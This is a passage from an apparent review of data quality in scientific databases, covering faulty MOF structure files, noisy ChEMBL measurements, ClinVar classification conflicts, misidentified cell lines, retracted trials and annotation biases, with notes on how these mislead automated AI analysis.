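Chung and Lah report that when White's team re-examined the top candidates from eight recent screening studies, 52% were chemically invalid. This is only slightly above the error rates of many databases, so by itself it does not show that screening concentrates errors, although there are reasons to expect that it does. *MOFChecker* (Jin, Jablonka and colleagues, 2025) describes one way an error can make a material look better. A large earlier dataset included carbon dioxide binding energies above 100 kilojoules per mole for MOFs with missing charges, but corrected, neutral versions would bind the gas with less than 60 kilojoules per mole.

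A candidate MOF with a faulty database file may still be a good material, because the real MOF may perform better or worse than predicted. *Identification of Metal–Organic Frameworks for near Practical Energy Limit CO2 Capture* notes that researchers have in effect never screened the correct versions of these materials.

### Sorting and repairing the structures

The maintainers of CoRE MOF responded by separating structures that are ready for simulation from those that are not. In earlier releases, they had tried to fix disordered structures by deleting partly occupied atoms or editing them by hand. In the 2025 update, Zhao and colleagues left these problems unresolved and labeled the structures "not computation-ready". To count as ready, a structure must have an occupancy of 1 for every atom and pass two independent checking programs. Of 40,837 files, 17,202 passed and 23,635 did not. The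 files include multiple versions of some MOFs, with different amounts of solvent removed.

A file can fail even though it accurately describes a disordered crystal, because it doesn't give a simulation the single arrangement of atoms it needs. Some failures are also false alarms. One of the programs rejected SBMOF-1, a material known for separating xenon from krypton, because of the size it used for calcium atoms. The other accepted some copies of HKUST-1, one of the best-known MOFs, and rejected others.

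The two programs were MOFChecker and a bonding test from Chen and Manz (2020), *Identifying misbonded atoms in the 2019 CoRE metal–organic framework database*. MOFChecker first looks for geometric faults, such as overlapping atoms or carbon atoms with more than four neighbors. It then checks the charge, but differently from MOSAEC. MOSAEC assumes that the structure is neutral and checks whether the metal's oxidation state is possible, whereas MOFChecker uses a machine-learning model to predict a sensible oxidation state for the metal, adds the charges of everything else, and checks whether the total is zero. For SEYDUW, this would give 3+ for the yttrium and 7− for its ligands. The net charge of 4− matches the four missing hydrogens, and such information helps with repairs.

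Jin and colleagues found that 38% of structures in the 2014 version of CoRE failed at least one of MOFChecker's tests, mostly because of their charge. In a collection maintained by the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, 35.3% failed. They checked samples by hand and confirmed MOFChecker's results for 97.5% of 200 structures that had passed and 92% of 300 that had failed. MOFChecker can typically repair about half of the faulty structures by adding hydrogens, ions or linkers.

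For the 2019 version of CoRE, estimates of the share of faulty or unusable structures depend on the method:

| Method | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Manz's test | Overlapping atoms, missing hydrogens, irregular bonds | About 25% |
| Automated and manual comparison with the original papers | Missing or duplicated atoms, missing ligands, wrong charges | About 46% |
| Chen and Manz's test plus MOFChecker | Failing either program | 46% |

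The last two figures agree closely, but they count different things and may not cover the same structures. The third row also shows that a change in policy can greatly alter the count. In the original 2019 release, only 2,930 of the 19,081 files were labeled as not ready. The number rose to 8,714 after Zhao and colleagues applied the new checks.

Zhao and colleagues also removed structures from retracted papers and from papers with an official expression of concern. They note that several hundred published MOF structures came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. A fabricated structure can be chemically perfect, so tests of bonding and charge might not catch it. The CoRE MOF Database website lists another release in August 2025, which added newer materials and used four checking programs, including MOSAEC.

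One of the four is MOFClassifier, a machine-learning model that learns what sound structures look like without being given chemical rules. Chung and Lah report that it accepted some familiar MOFs that the rule-based programs had wrongly rejected. It gives each structure only an overall score and does not show which atoms are causing the problem.

Some errors cannot be resolved from the structure file alone. In a nickel MOF called BAKGIF, the original crystallographers had spread some hydrogens over several positions with an occupancy of one quarter each, and a curator later misassigned them. Chung and Lah think it equally plausible that those hydrogens were never there and undetected positive ions in the pores balanced the charge. Neither the file nor the paper contains enough information to decide. They also describe LitMOF, a team of AI agents that compares structure files with the original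 papers and repairs them, but consider it a proof of concept until someone tests it independently on a large scale.

### The case for keeping flagged structures

Some researchers doubt that a failed test is a good reason to discard a structure. *The Open DAC 2025 Dataset for Sorbent Discovery in Direct Air Capture* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly 60 million quantum-mechanical calculations on gases in about 15,000 MOFs. The researchers call the validity of oxidation-state tests "unclear". Their calculations don't need formal oxidation states, because they treat each structure as neutral, let its atoms settle into a stable arrangement, and work out where the electrons go. The researchers therefore kept the structures that MOFChecker had flagged, and offer full and filtered versions of the dataset.

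Treating a structure as neutral does not restore its missing atoms, so a calculation may be accurate for the atoms in the file and still describe a material that nobody has made. The dataset's results also suggest that filtering helps. Sriram and colleagues trained the same type of model on the full and filtered versions and tested both on 59 MOFs. The average error in adsorption energy (how strongly a gas sticks to the framework) was 0.125 electronvolts with the full data and 0.087 with the filtered data. On one measure, the model trained on the full data did worse than guessing the average value every time. This is one small test, and the filter was an early version of MOFChecker, so it provides little evidence about oxidation-state tests in particular.

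A correct structure can still have a wrong computed property. Sriram and colleagues rechecked 100 random systems from their 2023 dataset and found that about 7% had errors above 0.2 electronvolts because the original settings were too coarse. They also found a problem with the baseline for adsorption energy, which researchers calculate by subtracting the energies of the empty metal-organic framework and the free gas from the energy of the two together. In many cases, the gas had shifted the framework into a more stable shape, which it kept when the gas was removed, so the 2023 adsorption energies wrongly included that extra stability. Using the more stable empty framework as the baseline weakened the typical adsorption energy by more than 0.1 electronvolts. Anyone who combines values from the 2023 dataset and the later release would be mixing two baselines.

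### Measured values for drug-like molecules

ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, contains more than 2.4 million molecules, and some of its records are wrong. A curator or author may have drawn the wrong molecule, or the mirror image of the right one. Someone may have confused micromolar with nanomolar, which makes a drug look a thousand times stronger or weaker than it is. A paper may repeat an older measurement, so that one experiment looks like two. ChEMBL marks many suspicious values and possible duplicates but leaves them in the database, so users have to filter them out.

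*Trust, But Verify* (Fourches, Muratov and Tropsha, 2010) cites error rates for chemical structures of 0.1% to 3.4% in several databases, and as high as 8% in WOMBAT, a collection drawn from medicinal chemistry papers. These rates are far below those for MOFs, partly because a typical drug molecule has no metal atoms, loose ions or solvent-filled pores, which software can misinterpret.

Other values are correct but not comparable. The most common measure of a drug's strength is its IC50, the concentration that cuts the activity of a target by half. For a drug that competes with an enzyme's natural substrate (the molecule the enzyme acts on), the IC50 depends on how much substrate the laboratory adds:

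IC50 = Ki × (1 + [S]/Km)

Here Ki is the drug's actual binding strength, [S] is the substrate concentration, and Km is a constant for the enzyme and substrate. If one laboratory sets [S] equal to Km and another sets it to nine times Km, they will report 2Ki and 10Ki, a fivefold difference, even though neither has made a mistake.

Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources Is a Source of Significant Noise*, measured how much such differences matter in ChEMBL. They looked for compounds that at least two assays (laboratory tests) had measured against the same target, and compared the results. They did this first with minimal filtering, and then only for pairs of assays whose descriptions in ChEMBL largely matched:

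| | Minimal filtering | Matching assay descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| IC50 values more than twofold apart | Almost 65% | 48% |
| IC50 values more than tenfold apart | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement in ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

A τ of 1 means two assays always rank compounds in the same order. With a τ of 0.51, they agree on which of two compounds is stronger about three times in four. Stricter matching helps but leaves much less data.

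The noise was similar for Ki values. Ki should not depend on the amount of substrate, so differences in substrate cannot fully explain the noise. Other experimental conditions may vary between laboratories, and some records may be wrong.

The earlier *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* (Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues, 2013) found that IC50 values in ChEMBL varied only 25% more than Ki values, and concluded that mixing IC50 data added a moderate amount of noise. The two studies agree that IC50 is not much noisier than Ki, but Kalliokoski and colleagues were less concerned about pooling data. Moderate noise may be acceptable for spotting broad patterns across thousands of compounds, but it is a more serious problem for an AI agent that has to choose between two similar drug candidates using one measurement of each.

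The MOF audits and the ChEMBL comparisons count different things. MOSAEC and MOFChecker look for chemically wrong structures, and would not detect that two correct values came from different methods. Landrum and Riniker count disagreements, which include both wrong entries and correct ones that are not comparable, so a 27% rate of tenfold disagreement does not mean that 27% of ChEMBL's entries are wrong. Their method also cannot detect errors in compounds that only one assay has measured.

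### Faults in benchmark datasets

Researchers often test new machine-learning methods on ready-made datasets, and errors in those datasets can distort comparisons between methods. Walters (2023), in *We Need Better Benchmarks for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery*, described errors in MoleculeNet, a popular collection of chemistry datasets. MoleculeNet's dataset on which drugs reach the brain contained 59 duplicated structures, ten of which had contradictory labels, so the same molecule was listed as both reaching the brain and not reaching it. Another 11 entries showed nitrogen atoms with four bonds and no charge, which is chemically impossible.

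MoleculeNet's dataset on BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, has less obvious faults. It leaves the three-dimensional arrangement around at least one atom unspecified in 71% of its molecules, even though mirror-image forms of a drug can differ greatly in strength. Its measurements came from 55 papers, whose laboratories are unlikely to have all used the same procedure, so the values may not belong in one dataset even if they are all accurate.

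Duplicate entries can inflate a model's test score even when every copy is correct, because the model can memorize the answer for any material that appears in both the training data and the test data. Well-known metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) are especially likely to recur, because many groups have made them and deposited nearly identical structures. Of the 6,984 distinct MOFs that Zhao and colleagues identified, 706 had more than one entry. Gibaldi and colleagues removed duplicates from part of their MOF database by comparing the distances between atoms, since two files for the same material can have different names and slightly different coordinates.

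Measurement noise also limits how well any model can appear to perform. Sriram and colleagues compared their models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how readily MOFs take up carbon dioxide and nitrogen at low pressure. Where several laboratories had measured the same MOF, their results differed by almost as much as the best model's average error. Once a model's error is as low as the disagreement between laboratories, reducing it further may only mean that the model has learned the quirks of particular laboratories.

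## Error counts in biomedical records

Software can reject a crystal structure that breaks the rules of chemistry, but there is no such rule for deciding whether a human genetic variant causes disease. Laboratories have to weigh several kinds of evidence, such as how common the variant is and whether it accompanies the disease in families. ClinVar collects their judgements. Because there is no set of correct answers to check these against, researchers mostly estimate ClinVar's reliability by counting how often laboratories disagree or change their minds.

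### ClinVar's classes and stars

For diseases caused by a single gene, laboratories mainly sort genetic variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2024) explains that "likely" means 90% to 99% confidence. "Uncertain significance" therefore covers variants with a 10% to 90% chance of being pathogenic.

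ClinVar combines the submissions about each variant into an overall classification. It also awards up to four stars, which ClinVar defines as follows:

| Stars | Support for the classification |
|---|---|
| 4 | A practice guideline |
| 3 | An expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters who explain their criteria and agree |
| 1 | One submitter who explains the criteria, or several who disagree |
| 0 | No explained criteria, or no classification |

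The stars describe how much review a classification has had, and a program can easily misread them. One star may mean that only one laboratory has submitted a classification or that several laboratories contradict each other. Two stars mean that laboratories agree, but they may all have relied on the same paper. An expert panel's classification becomes the overall classification, and any disagreement from other laboratories appears only in their individual submissions.

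ClinVar staff do not curate the classifications that laboratories submit. Anyone who thinks one is wrong can submit a competing classification, which may create a visible conflict. The exception is OMIM, a catalog of human genes and genetic disorders, which supplies entries without an explicit class. ClinVar assigns one using keywords in the entry's title, and defaults to "pathogenic" if the title matches none of the listed keywords.

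### Disagreements between laboratories

*Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease* (Lazareva, Barbitoff and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,296,245 variants in genes linked to inherited disorders. ClinVar had marked 131,092 of them (5.7%) as conflicting at least once between April 2018 and April 2024. Most of the conflicts involved an "uncertain" classification, and only 6.4% of the variants were first classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. By the end of the period, laboratories had resolved about one in ten conflicts.

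The 5.7% understates how often laboratories disagree when they assess the same variant, because a variant with a single submission cannot have a conflict. Some genes have much higher rates. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* reports that in ClinVar's December 2025 data, 7% of variants in the cholesterol gene *LDLR* and 17% of those in *APOB* had conflicting classifications. Submitters had also wrongly linked more than 60% of the *APOB* variants to both high and low cholesterol. ClinVar's conflict label would not reveal this mistake, because it is based on classifications, not diseases.

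Databases also conflict with each other. *GDC*, an account of a data resource on hearing loss, compares four collections of variants. Of the 35,702 variants that at least one collection listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 22% also had a conflicting classification of uncertain or benign. HGMD, one of the four, listed 640 variants as disease-causing or possibly disease-causing, but another collection reclassified them as benign or likely benign. Of these, 467 were too common in the population to cause a rare form of deafness.

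According to *A comparative survey of functional evidence use in hearing and vision loss*, 57% of ClinVar entries were uncertain or conflicting in July 2025, a problem that affects some ancestries more than others. An AI agent that sorted variants into "harmful" and "everything else" would treat more than two million unresolved entries as harmless.

### Classifications that change

Bennett and colleagues followed 151,368 variants at four clinical laboratories, and 96.7% kept their original classification. But the two laboratories that had recorded every assessment had each assessed most of their variants only once. Among the variants they reassessed, the classification changed for 12% at one laboratory and 25% at the other. These rates probably overstate the error among variants that nobody revisited, since laboratories have more reason to reassess a variant when new evidence appears. *Variant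 classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (Hahn, 2024) reports that in Ontario's hereditary cancer clinics, laboratories reassessed 23.7% of variants and reclassified 7.2%, mostly to a less harmful class.

In The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, a scientist at the testing company Invitae describes the company's study of two million variants. Only about 0.06% of reclassifications were complete reversals, from benign to pathogenic or the other way. Most confirmed a "likely" classification or settled an uncertain one. But the study judged Invitae's early classifications by its later ones, so it would count any mistake the company never noticed as correct.

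Older data from ClinVar itself show more changes. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* tracked 4,917 variants that were classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic at some point between 2014 and 2020. About a third changed class or star rating, usually because the evidence grew stronger. The evidence grew weaker for 8% of all the variants tracked, most often when a one-star pathogenic variant was reclassified as conflicting.

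A variant's classification can also change when the classification rules change. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc*, a history of Invitae's classification system, counts 3,834 uncertain variants that the company later reclassified. In 73% of these cases, the company used types of evidence that were not in its rules when it first classified the variant. An agent therefore needs to know the date of a classification and which version of the rules was used.

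*Integrating enriched case data from national laboratory testing with population-based case-control analyses* checks ClinVar against outside evidence by comparing how often variants in five breast cancer genes occur in patients and in other people, using data from 325,345 cases. There were enough data to assess 120 single-amino-acid changes that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The comparison supported ClinVar for 85 of them but pointed toward benign for 24. Not all 24 are errors, because some are known or suspected to raise cancer risk only modestly, and the test looked for a larger effect. ClinVar's benign labels were supported more often, with 178 of the 203 assessed supported and 13 contradicted.

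After a laboratory corrects its classification of a genetic variant, patients' health records may still contain the old one. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) compared the health records of 5,158 patients with ClinVar and found that at least 1.6% of the classifications in use were outdated. In 26 cases the laboratory had updated ClinVar, but nobody had told the patient.

### Experiments on the wrong cells

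Much of what databases record about genes and drugs comes from experiments on cell lines, which are cells that laboratories keep growing for years and share. If a few cells of a faster-growing line get into a culture, they can take it over while the label stays the same. The best-known contaminant is HeLa, a line started in 1951 from a cervical cancer sample.

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how many papers describe experiments on the wrong cells. They took 451 cell lines with no known genuine stock from an international register of misidentified lines, and searched for papers that cited the original description of a line or named it in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 32,755 papers, a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. Other papers had cited these more than 500,000 times, although a citation does not mean that the later work depended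 on the mistake.

In random samples, 6.5% of the papers did not belong in the count. The search probably missed many more that did belong, because papers often name their cell lines only in the methods section. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (Weiskirchen, 2026) cites a later study that found 8,497 papers using a single line, HEp-2, and describing it as cancer of the larynx, when the cells were actually HeLa. Another 1,397 papers presented HeLa cells as normal intestine.

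Exposing a misidentified cell line does not stop people from using it. In 2001 researchers showed that ALVA-31, supposedly a distinct prostate cancer line, was identical to another called PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 20 later papers that used ALVA-31, and only two that mentioned the problem. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 to check that the result did not depend on the type of cell. An AI agent reading that paper would count the result as confirmed in two cell lines when it had been tested in only one. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports that researchers used a group of throat cancer lines more and more even after the lines' contamination with HeLa became public.

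Estimates of the share of misidentified cell lines depend on which lines researchers count. Horbach and Halffman note that only 0.6% of all known lines were misidentified, but most lines are rarely used. Weiskirchen cites a 1999 survey that put the share at 18% among commonly used human tumor lines. The best guide to current practice is *Cell line authentication*, which checked 4,138 human cell lines in 747 manuscripts submitted for peer review over three years. At least 216 lines (5.2%) were misidentified. Authors never supplied valid identity tests for about a quarter of the lines, so the real figure may be higher.

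### Gene names that became dates

Spreadsheet programs can damage a correct list of genes as soon as someone opens it. Excel converts the gene name SEPT2 to the date "2-Sep". It can also treat an identifier with the letter E between digits as a number in scientific notation and round it.

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reports that about a fifth of genomics papers with gene lists in accompanying Excel files had at least one damaged gene name. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the search on 11,117 papers, 30.9% of which had damaged names. A single damaged name is enough for a paper to count, so the share of individual gene names affected is far smaller.

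The committee that names human genes has since renamed the most vulnerable ones (SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2), but old files still contain the errors. An agent that matches gene names automatically may drop the unrecognized entries without warning, which would remove the same few gene families from one analysis after another.

### Retracted trials in medical evidence

A retraction should warn readers not to rely on a paper, but its results may already be part of other work. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, followed this process in medicine. They identified 1,330 retracted randomized trials and searched their citations for meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate. They found 4,095 that included a retracted trial and could reproduce the original result of 3,902. They then recalculated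 each one without the retracted trials:

| Change in the result | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages are adjusted for overlap, since one trial can appear in many meta-analyses. Results based on few trials were the most fragile. In one meta-analysis of ACE inhibitors, which are blood pressure drugs, four trials together suggested that the drugs might help patients walk farther. Two of the trials were later retracted, and the other two showed that patients walked a shorter distance. In 5% of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted.

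Some of these changes may come from having less data rather than from removing false data. The study did not test the effect of removing sound trials. It did compare trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, and reported similar effects. But the percentages and confidence intervals for the second group are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for a much larger set of meta-analyses of treatment benefits. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison is of little use.

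Xu and colleagues also traced 68 reviews with seriously altered results to 157 clinical guideline documents that cited them. The recommendations in those documents are not necessarily wrong, because a guideline can cite a review without using the altered result. For example, one guideline on nausea after surgery cited a review whose comparison of two drugs reversed when the retracted trials were removed, but the guideline had not used that comparison.

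Earlier studies disagree about how much retracted papers affect meta-analyses. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing the retracted papers made no significant difference, and another in which removing them changed more than half of the 22 meta-analyses. The 2025 study deserves more weight because it is far larger and recalculated every result.

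Xu and colleagues found that 38% of the affected reviews were published after at least one of their trials had already been retracted, so a check before publication could have caught the problem. Human reviewers often fail to check, as do some AI tools that cite retracted papers. In the other 62%, the retractions came after publication, so someone would have had to check again, and few do. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

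These figures cover medical reviews, so they do not measure how often curated databases remove an annotation when its source is retracted. Under ClinVar's rules, a classification based on a retracted paper stays unchanged until the laboratory that submitted it revises it, though other laboratories can add competing classifications.

### Papers from paper mills

Paper mills produced 172 of the 1,330 retracted trials, or 13%. This figure is weak evidence of how common paper-mill trials are in the literature as a whole, because it counts only papers that someone caught and a journal retracted.

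Broader estimates rely on software that looks for papers resembling known fakes. *How big is science's fake-paper problem?* (Van Noorden, 2023) reports an analysis in which the wording of about 3% of biology and medicine papers published in 2022 closely matched that of known paper-mill products. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles. The model flagged about 10% of 2.6 million cancer papers.

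The two figures cover different fields and periods, and neither is a count of proven fakes. Honest authors may use the same stock phrases as a paper mill, and because most papers are genuine, even a low rate of false alarms means many genuine papers are flagged. The software may also miss fakes that do not resemble the ones already caught.

### What a record can reveal

Some of these errors leave a trace in the record, while others require a look at its source:

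| Error | Visible in the record? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting variant classification | Usually, but an expert panel's verdict can hide it | Individual submissions |
| Outdated variant classification | Only the date gives a hint | Newer evidence and current rules |
| Misidentified cell line | Only if the record names the line | Register of false lines, or a DNA test of the cells |
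| Gene name turned into a date | Yes | Original data file, to recover the name |
| Retracted trial in a meta-analysis | Rarely | Retraction status of every included trial |
| Paper-mill article | Sometimes, as suspicious wording | Raw data and the laboratory itself |

Checking the register cannot always show whether a cell line is genuine. Of the 216 misidentified lines in the submitted manuscripts, 126 were known false lines with no genuine stock. In many other cases a genuine version exists, and only a test can show which version a laboratory used. Weiskirchen puts the cost of a DNA test at under €40, but the test requires a sample of the cells, which an AI scientist working only on a computer does not have. The AI scientist has to rely on what the submitter reported, and Pop and colleagues warn that databases cannot readily verify the provenance that submitters supply.

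## Studies of what databases over-represent and leave out

Even a database with no false entries can mislead if its coverage is uneven. Databases cover some genes, populations and chemical reactions far more fully than others, and record few failed experiments.

### Attention to genes

Biologists concentrate on a small part of the human genome. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. Genes that had appeared in publications by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

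To find out why, the team trained a model to predict the number of papers about a gene from 430 of the gene's physical, chemical and biological features. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical order. A model with just 15 features did almost as well. Biologists had already suspected that these features, such as how much RNA cells make from a gene, affect how easy the gene is to study with older methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87. How much a gene is studied therefore seems to depend heavily on how easy it is to study and on earlier research.

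Databases also have this imbalance. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018) measured it in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and close to 1 if a few genes have nearly all of them. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. But this calculation left out genes with no annotations, and the number of annotated genes grew from 9,664 to 17,314. If the calculation includes all 20,698 protein-coding genes on the study's list, the coefficient falls from about 0.65 to 0.56. More genes had at least one annotation by 2017, but annotations were spread less evenly among those genes. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* also finds that the bias remains high.

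### Does attention follow importance?

Researchers may study some genes more because those genes matter more. Stoeger and colleagues found some support for this. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely to be sensitive to damaging mutations, or to turn up in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which search many people's DNA for variants linked to a trait. But the most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. These ratios are not directly comparable, since a gene that is more likely to matter may also matter more. The gene features and the history of related genes predicted US government funding with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links to disease.

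Haynes and colleagues found even less connection between how much a gene is studied and how important it is. They combined data on gene activity in 104 conditions from more than 41,000 patients. The number of papers linking a gene to a disease had almost no correlation (−0.003) with the evidence that the gene's activity changes in that disease. Gene activity is an imperfect test, because a gene can cause disease without a change in its activity, but the number of papers did not correlate significantly with GWAS evidence either. The analysis covered only gene–disease pairs with at least ten papers, so it cannot show whether well-studied links are more reliable than barely studied ones. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, likewise found no sign that the amount of research on cancer genes tracks objective measures of their significance.

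*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, to tolerate more mutations and to be active in fewer tissues. Their tolerance of mutations suggests that some of these genes matter less. A gene active in only a few tissues is harder to study, but it could still be important in those tissues.

Genome-wide experiments do not by themselves correct the bias toward well-studied genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that these experiments often flag understudied genes, but researchers drop them when they summarize and write up the results. In early papers on COVID-19, researchers mostly ignored human genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease unless those genes were already well studied, according to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to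 pre-established research patterns*.

### Why enrichment analysis favors familiar genes

Biologists often use enrichment analysis to interpret a long list of genes from an experiment. Software checks whether any Gene Ontology term covers more of the listed genes than chance would predict. Researchers then tend to follow up the genes that belong to the significant terms.

A gene with more terms has more chances to be among them. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* found more than 1,000 terms for the gene TGFB1, two for C6orf62, and none for 611 other protein-coding genes. Suppose that all of these genes are on the list with equally strong experimental evidence, and that each term independently has a 1% chance of coming out significant. A gene with *k* terms then has a chance of 1 − 0.99^*k* of belonging to at least one significant term:

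| Gene | Number of terms | Chance of belonging to a significant term |
|---|---|---|
| Unannotated gene | 0 | 0% |
| C6orf62 | 2 | 2% |
| TGFB1 | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

Real terms overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but TGFB1 would still have a large advantage. Haynes and colleagues point out that follow-up experiments then add more annotations to genes like TGFB1, while unannotated genes drop out of the analysis.

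### Why knowledge graphs favor well-connected genes

A knowledge graph represents facts as a network, with links for the relationships between things such as genes, drugs and diseases. Drug researchers use software to predict missing links, for example to find new genes associated with melanoma. In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) tested how much these predictions depend on a gene's degree, meaning its total number of links of any kind.

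They mainly used Hetionet, a graph with 2.2 million links, and a model called TransE. TransE gives every gene and disease a position in an abstract space, and represents each type of relationship as a shift from one position to another. It scores a possible link as follows:

score = −‖disease + association − gene‖

The model starts at the disease's position, applies the "association" shift, and gives genes closer to the resulting position higher scores. For all 137 diseases in the graph, genes with more links tended to get higher scores. The team saw the same pattern with four other models, two other graphs and three other prediction tasks, though it was weaker in some of them.

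For example, the gene UBC, which helps cells mark proteins for destruction, has almost 10,000 links in Hetionet, but only one is to a disease. TransE still ranked it among the top 100 genes for every disease. It ranked UBC 59th for Parkinson's disease using Hetionet, but 1,599th using a different graph in which several other genes had similar numbers of links.

In another experiment, the team added random links to TRG, a gene that had only one link and ranked last for both breast cancer and a rare eye disease. As the links accumulated, TRG rose to be among the top candidates for both diseases. An AI agent that accepted the model's ranking could therefore mistake the amount of data on a gene for evidence about a disease.

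Degree can still be a useful clue, because a gene with one known disease link is more likely to have another. But standard tests may exaggerate its value. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* found that almost no gene in its curated test lists of disease genes had fewer than 15 publications, so a model that favors familiar genes can do well on such lists. *Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations* (2022) partly addresses this with a setting that lets users raise or lower the influence of degree. Lowering it ranks less familiar genes higher but somewhat reduces measured performance.

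### Heart-muscle variants in Black Americans

Gaps in coverage can also lead to wrong diagnoses. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about one person in 500 and can kill young athletes. If a laboratory identifies a genetic variant as the cause, relatives who carry it get regular heart checks and may have to give up some sports, while those without it can stop being monitored. If the variant is harmless, both groups get the wrong advice.

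*Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) examined 94 variants that the HGMD database had listed as causes of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and that also appeared in DNA data from 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. Five of the variants were far too common to be plausible causes, and all five were more common in Black Americans. About 27% of Black Americans carried the most common one, in the gene TNNT2. Only 0.2% of people have the disease, so even if every Black American with it carried this variant, fewer than 1% of carriers would be ill.

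The mistakes began with small studies that compared patients with healthy volunteers, or controls. A French study of 197 patients and 100 controls had reported one of the five variants, G278E in the gene MYBPC3. Some of the patients had African ancestry, but the paper did not report whether any of the controls did. If the controls were mostly of European ancestry, a harmless variant that is common in people of African ancestry would probably appear only in the patients, and so look like a cause of their disease.

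The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Each person has two copies of the gene, so the chance that at least one of *n* controls carries the variant is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^(2*n*)

Here *q* is the share of gene copies that have the variant, which is 1.57% in Black Americans and 0.0122% in white Americans. The chance of finding the variant is about 2% with 100 white controls and about 96% with 100 Black controls. Manrai and colleagues calculated that even 200 controls of whom only 10% were Black would have had a 50% chance of exposing the mistake.

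They then searched the records of a leading genetic-testing laboratory in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients received reports that classified G278E or one other of the five variants as pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. Five of these patients had African ancestry, and the records did not give the ancestry of the other two. For six more patients, reports listed one of these two variants as uncertain or debated. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign, but in 2016 HGMD still listed four of the five common variants in its most harmful category.

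The case shows how accurate DNA sequences from too narrow a group of people can produce a false entry in a disease database, but thirteen patients at one laboratory are too few to show how often such errors occur.

### Ancestry in newer data

Genetic studies still rely mainly on people of European ancestry. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) puts their share of all participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS) at 90.53% in mid-2025. The University of Oxford, which runs a public monitor of these figures, reports 89.31% for March 2020 and 95.67% for a later, unspecified date. Such counts can include the same person once for each study that uses their DNA, so a heavily used collection can shift the figures.

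Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a study of genetic tests for cardiomyopathy in which laboratories found a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 29.0% of white patients and 18.4% of patients from underrepresented groups. Inconclusive results were more common among patients from underrepresented groups (39.8%) than among white patients (24.6%). Genetic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, also tend to work less well for people of African ancestry. An AI scientist that reported only a score's average accuracy would hide this difference.

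### Reactions that chemists choose

Chemists' habits also affect what databases contain. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied metal oxides that chemists crystallize with the help of amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. A major crystal database had 5,010 structures of these oxides, made with 415 amines. Just 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures.

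To check whether popular amines work better, the team tested 27 popular and 28 unpopular or unused ones. All were commercially available, and the two groups did not differ significantly in cost. The chemists ran 548 reactions, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within practical limits. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and it gives no sign that the popular amines work better.

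The team then trained one set of machine-learning models on reactions chosen by people and another on the random reactions. They tested the best model from each set on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that neither had seen:

| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 79% |
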